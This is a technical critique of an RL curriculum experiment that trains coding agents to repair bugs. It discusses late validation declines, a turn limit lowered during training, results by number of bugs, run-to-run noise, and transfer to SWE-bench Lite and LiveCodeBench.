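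The validation scores show when each run peaked, but not which agent is best. A score of 0.7 could mean that an agent usually fixes the only bug in a task, or that it fixes most of thirty bugs. The Easy and Medium stages of All Difficulties also can't be compared with each other, because the reward changes between them. Hard Only and the last stage of All Difficulties are the most comparable because they share a band and a reward, but the Hard Only agent had a context limit of 49,152 tokens and the other had 81,920.

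### Three late declines

Easy Only's held-out score declined during a 50-update extension after update 150. All Difficulties' score declined after update 72 of its Hard stage, and Hard Only's dropped sharply after update 400. Wu and colleagues plot these declines but don't state their size. They chose the selected checkpoint for its high score on about 30 tasks, so some later drop is expected from noise. Noise is less likely to explain Hard Only's sharp drop. In Chen and colleagues' mathematics run, by contrast, validation accuracy levelled off without falling.

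The researchers call the declines overfitting, but they also call Hard Only's decline a collapse. Training reward falls in a collapse but not in overfitting, so it can distinguish the two. Hao and colleagues traced one kind of collapse to the special markers that open a tool call or end a turn. Reinforcement learning made these markers too likely, so they began to appear in ordinary text, and eventually the model wrote almost nothing else. BuggyMLE ends a training rollout after three malformed turns in a row and gives it a fixed reward. A rising share of such rollouts after update 400 would suggest this kind of collapse, which new bugs alone would be unlikely to fix.

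The changes in reward and turn limit do not explain the declines well. In All Difficulties, the reward changed before the Medium stage, long before the final decline. The turn limit changed 52 updates before the selected checkpoint, and the held-out score rose in between. Easy Only and Hard Only also declined, although their reward and turn limit stayed the same throughout.

### A turn limit lowered during training

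The Hard stage of All Difficulties began with a limit of 80 turns. The average rollout took 67 turns, and 42% of rollouts reached the limit. After 20 updates, the researchers lowered the limit to 60 to save memory. Over the next ten updates, 81% of rollouts reached the limit and the reward fell.

Wu and colleagues attribute the fall to rollouts that ended before the agent could declare the repair finished. But their grader ignores that declaration and scores the repository the same way however a rollout ends. The fall more likely happened because the agent ran out of turns with repairs half done.

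The agent soon adapted, and its held-out score rose from 0.44 to 0.63 at update 72. By the end of the run, the average rollout took 45 turns and only 19% of rollouts reached the limit. A developer who stopped at the drop in reward would have missed most of that improvement. Rollouts kept getting shorter, so the agent may eventually have started to finish too early, which could have contributed to the final decline. A developer could check this by comparing the number of bugs left unfixed in short rollouts before and after update 72.

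### Do harder tasks postpone the decline?

Hard Only peaked after 400 updates and Easy Only after 150, although both used the same number of tasks and the same reward. This fits the idea that harder tasks postpone overfitting without preventing it. The evidence is weak because it comes from one reported run of each curriculum, and a noisy validation curve can move the apparent peak by many updates.

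The Hard stage of All Difficulties used the same band as Hard Only but peaked after 72 updates. The agent had already trained for 244 updates on easier versions of the same repositories, so it may have had less left to learn. The useful length of a stage apparently depends on what the agent has already learned as well as on task difficulty.

The 40 hard tasks also contained far more hunks than the 40 easy ones, 1,265 in total compared with 76. Hard Only might have lasted longer because the agent met more kinds of mistake, even if having thirty of them in one repository made no difference. A better control would split the hard tasks into about 1,265 single-hunk tasks and train on those for the same number of rollouts. If that run also lasted for hundreds of updates, variety would explain the delay better than difficulty.

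The number of passes does not fully fit either explanation. Hard Only declined after 100 passes over its tasks, the same amount of repetition that caused clear overfitting in the mathematics experiments with a fixed training budget. All Difficulties declined after only 18 passes over its hard tasks, but by then it had made 79 passes over the repositories.

### Results by number of bugs

The researchers tested the selected checkpoints on 22 repositories kept out of training, each with 1, 5, 10 or about 50 bugs. The table shows how many of the 22 repositories each agent fully repaired, followed by the share of individual bugs it fixed.

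| Agent | 1 bug | 5 bugs | 10 bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3 / 18% | 0 / 29% | 0 / 15% |
| Supervised training only | 11 / 50% | 1 / 37% | 0 / 25% |
| Easy Only | 11 / 50% | 0 / 32% | 0 / 37% |
| Hard Only | 5 / 59% | 4 / 64% | 2 / 67% |
| All Difficulties | 16 / 82% | 5 / 72% | 4 / 81% |

None of these agents fully repaired a repository with about 50 bugs. All Difficulties began its reinforcement learning from the supervised agent in the table.

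Each agent attempted each task once, so small differences mean little. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), agents attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times under identical settings, and their scores had standard deviations of up to 1.8 percentage points. With 22 tasks, similar randomness would give a standard deviation of nearly 9 points, or about two tasks. On ten-bug tasks, All Difficulties beat Hard Only by exactly two tasks, which Wu and colleagues describe as a doubling. Its 11-task lead on single-bug tasks is much more convincing.

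Training on hard tasks seems to have taught the agents to keep looking for bugs. Agents trained on Hard Only fixed about two thirds of the bugs in the 5-bug and 10-bug tasks, compared with about a third for those trained on Easy Only. In 17 of the 22 tasks at both levels, the Easy Only agents gave up early by replying without a tool call, which ends the rollout.

The same habit may have hurt Hard Only on single-bug tasks. It fixed 13 of the 22 bugs but completed only five repairs, and it ran out of time on 12 tasks. An agent trained only on repositories with dozens of bugs has had little reason to stop after finding one. This problem could not have shown up on the hard validation set. The researchers already had validation sets for all three bands, so testing the checkpoints on all of them would have taken little extra effort.

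Moving from easy to hard avoided both problems, but the experiment does not show that the order was responsible, because no run mixed the three bands at random or used only the medium band. The lack of a medium-only run matters because medium problems offered the best balance in a related study. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 3,036 programming problems of one difficulty at a time, with three random seeds. Easy problems gave quick gains but seemed to cause overfitting to simple tasks, while hard problems gave too few rewards to learn from quickly. In related experiments, runs that started with hard problems also varied much more between seeds than those that started with medium ones, so a single Hard Only run is especially weak evidence of how well training on hard tasks works.

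### Results outside the training environment

Two general programming benchmarks tested transfer on a larger scale. SWE-bench Lite has 300 software-repair tasks, and LiveCodeBench v6 has 1,055 programming problems that the model answers without tools.

| Agent | SWE-bench Lite | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 24.3% | 69.3% |
| Supervised training only | 18.3% | 61.3% |
| Easy Only | 17.0% | 68.3% |
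| Hard Only | 22.0% | 69.8% |
| All Difficulties | 33.0% | 71.3% |

All Difficulties solved 26 more of the 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks than the untrained model, a gain of 8.7 points. If scores vary between repeated tests as much as the noisiest ones that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 3.3 points, well below this gain. On LiveCodeBench, All Difficulties gained only 2 points, but the 95% confidence interval excludes zero. Easy Only's loss on SWE-bench Lite is also larger than chance would readily explain, while Hard Only's differences from the untrained model are small enough to be noise.

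Supervised training lowered both scores, and reinforcement learning then raised them by 14.7 and 10 points in the All Difficulties run. On SWE-bench Lite, 75.5% of the untrained model's tool calls succeeded, compared with 98.8% for All Difficulties and 99.2% for Hard Only. But Hard Only solved slightly fewer tasks than the untrained model, so more reliable tool use cannot explain the whole gain in the All Difficulties run.

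The gain may still come partly from the larger and more varied supervised training. Wu and colleagues argue that the 411 repairs with written reasoning, which were part of that training, played a minor role, citing the supervised agent's poor score. But supervised training can prepare a model to learn from reinforcement without raising the score itself. They also argue that the score-based reward in the Easy stage was not important, because Easy Only and Hard Only did worse while using the other reward throughout, but those runs differed in many other ways. Starting all three curricula from the same supervised checkpoint, with the same reward, would separate these effects from the effect of the tasks.

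Transfer was weaker on tasks that were less like repair. When All Difficulties built machine-learning solutions from scratch, its average leaderboard position rose by 1.5 and 2.1 percentile points in two settings and fell by 6.2 in a third, but all three differences could be noise. On 34 longer software tasks from DeepSWE, it passed 12.2% of the tests that a correct fix should satisfy, compared with 3.3% for the untrained model, but neither model solved any of the tasks.

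The researchers report scores on outside benchmarks only for the untrained model, the supervised agent and the selected checkpoints. It is therefore unclear whether performance on SWE-bench Lite peaked when the validation score did, or whether it also declined late in training. Testing ten checkpoints of the All Difficulties run on SWE-bench Lite would take 3,000 rollouts, about 12% of the 25,280 used for reinforcement learning up to the selected checkpoint. If the gain had already appeared by the end of the Easy stage, the harder tasks would have contributed little to it.
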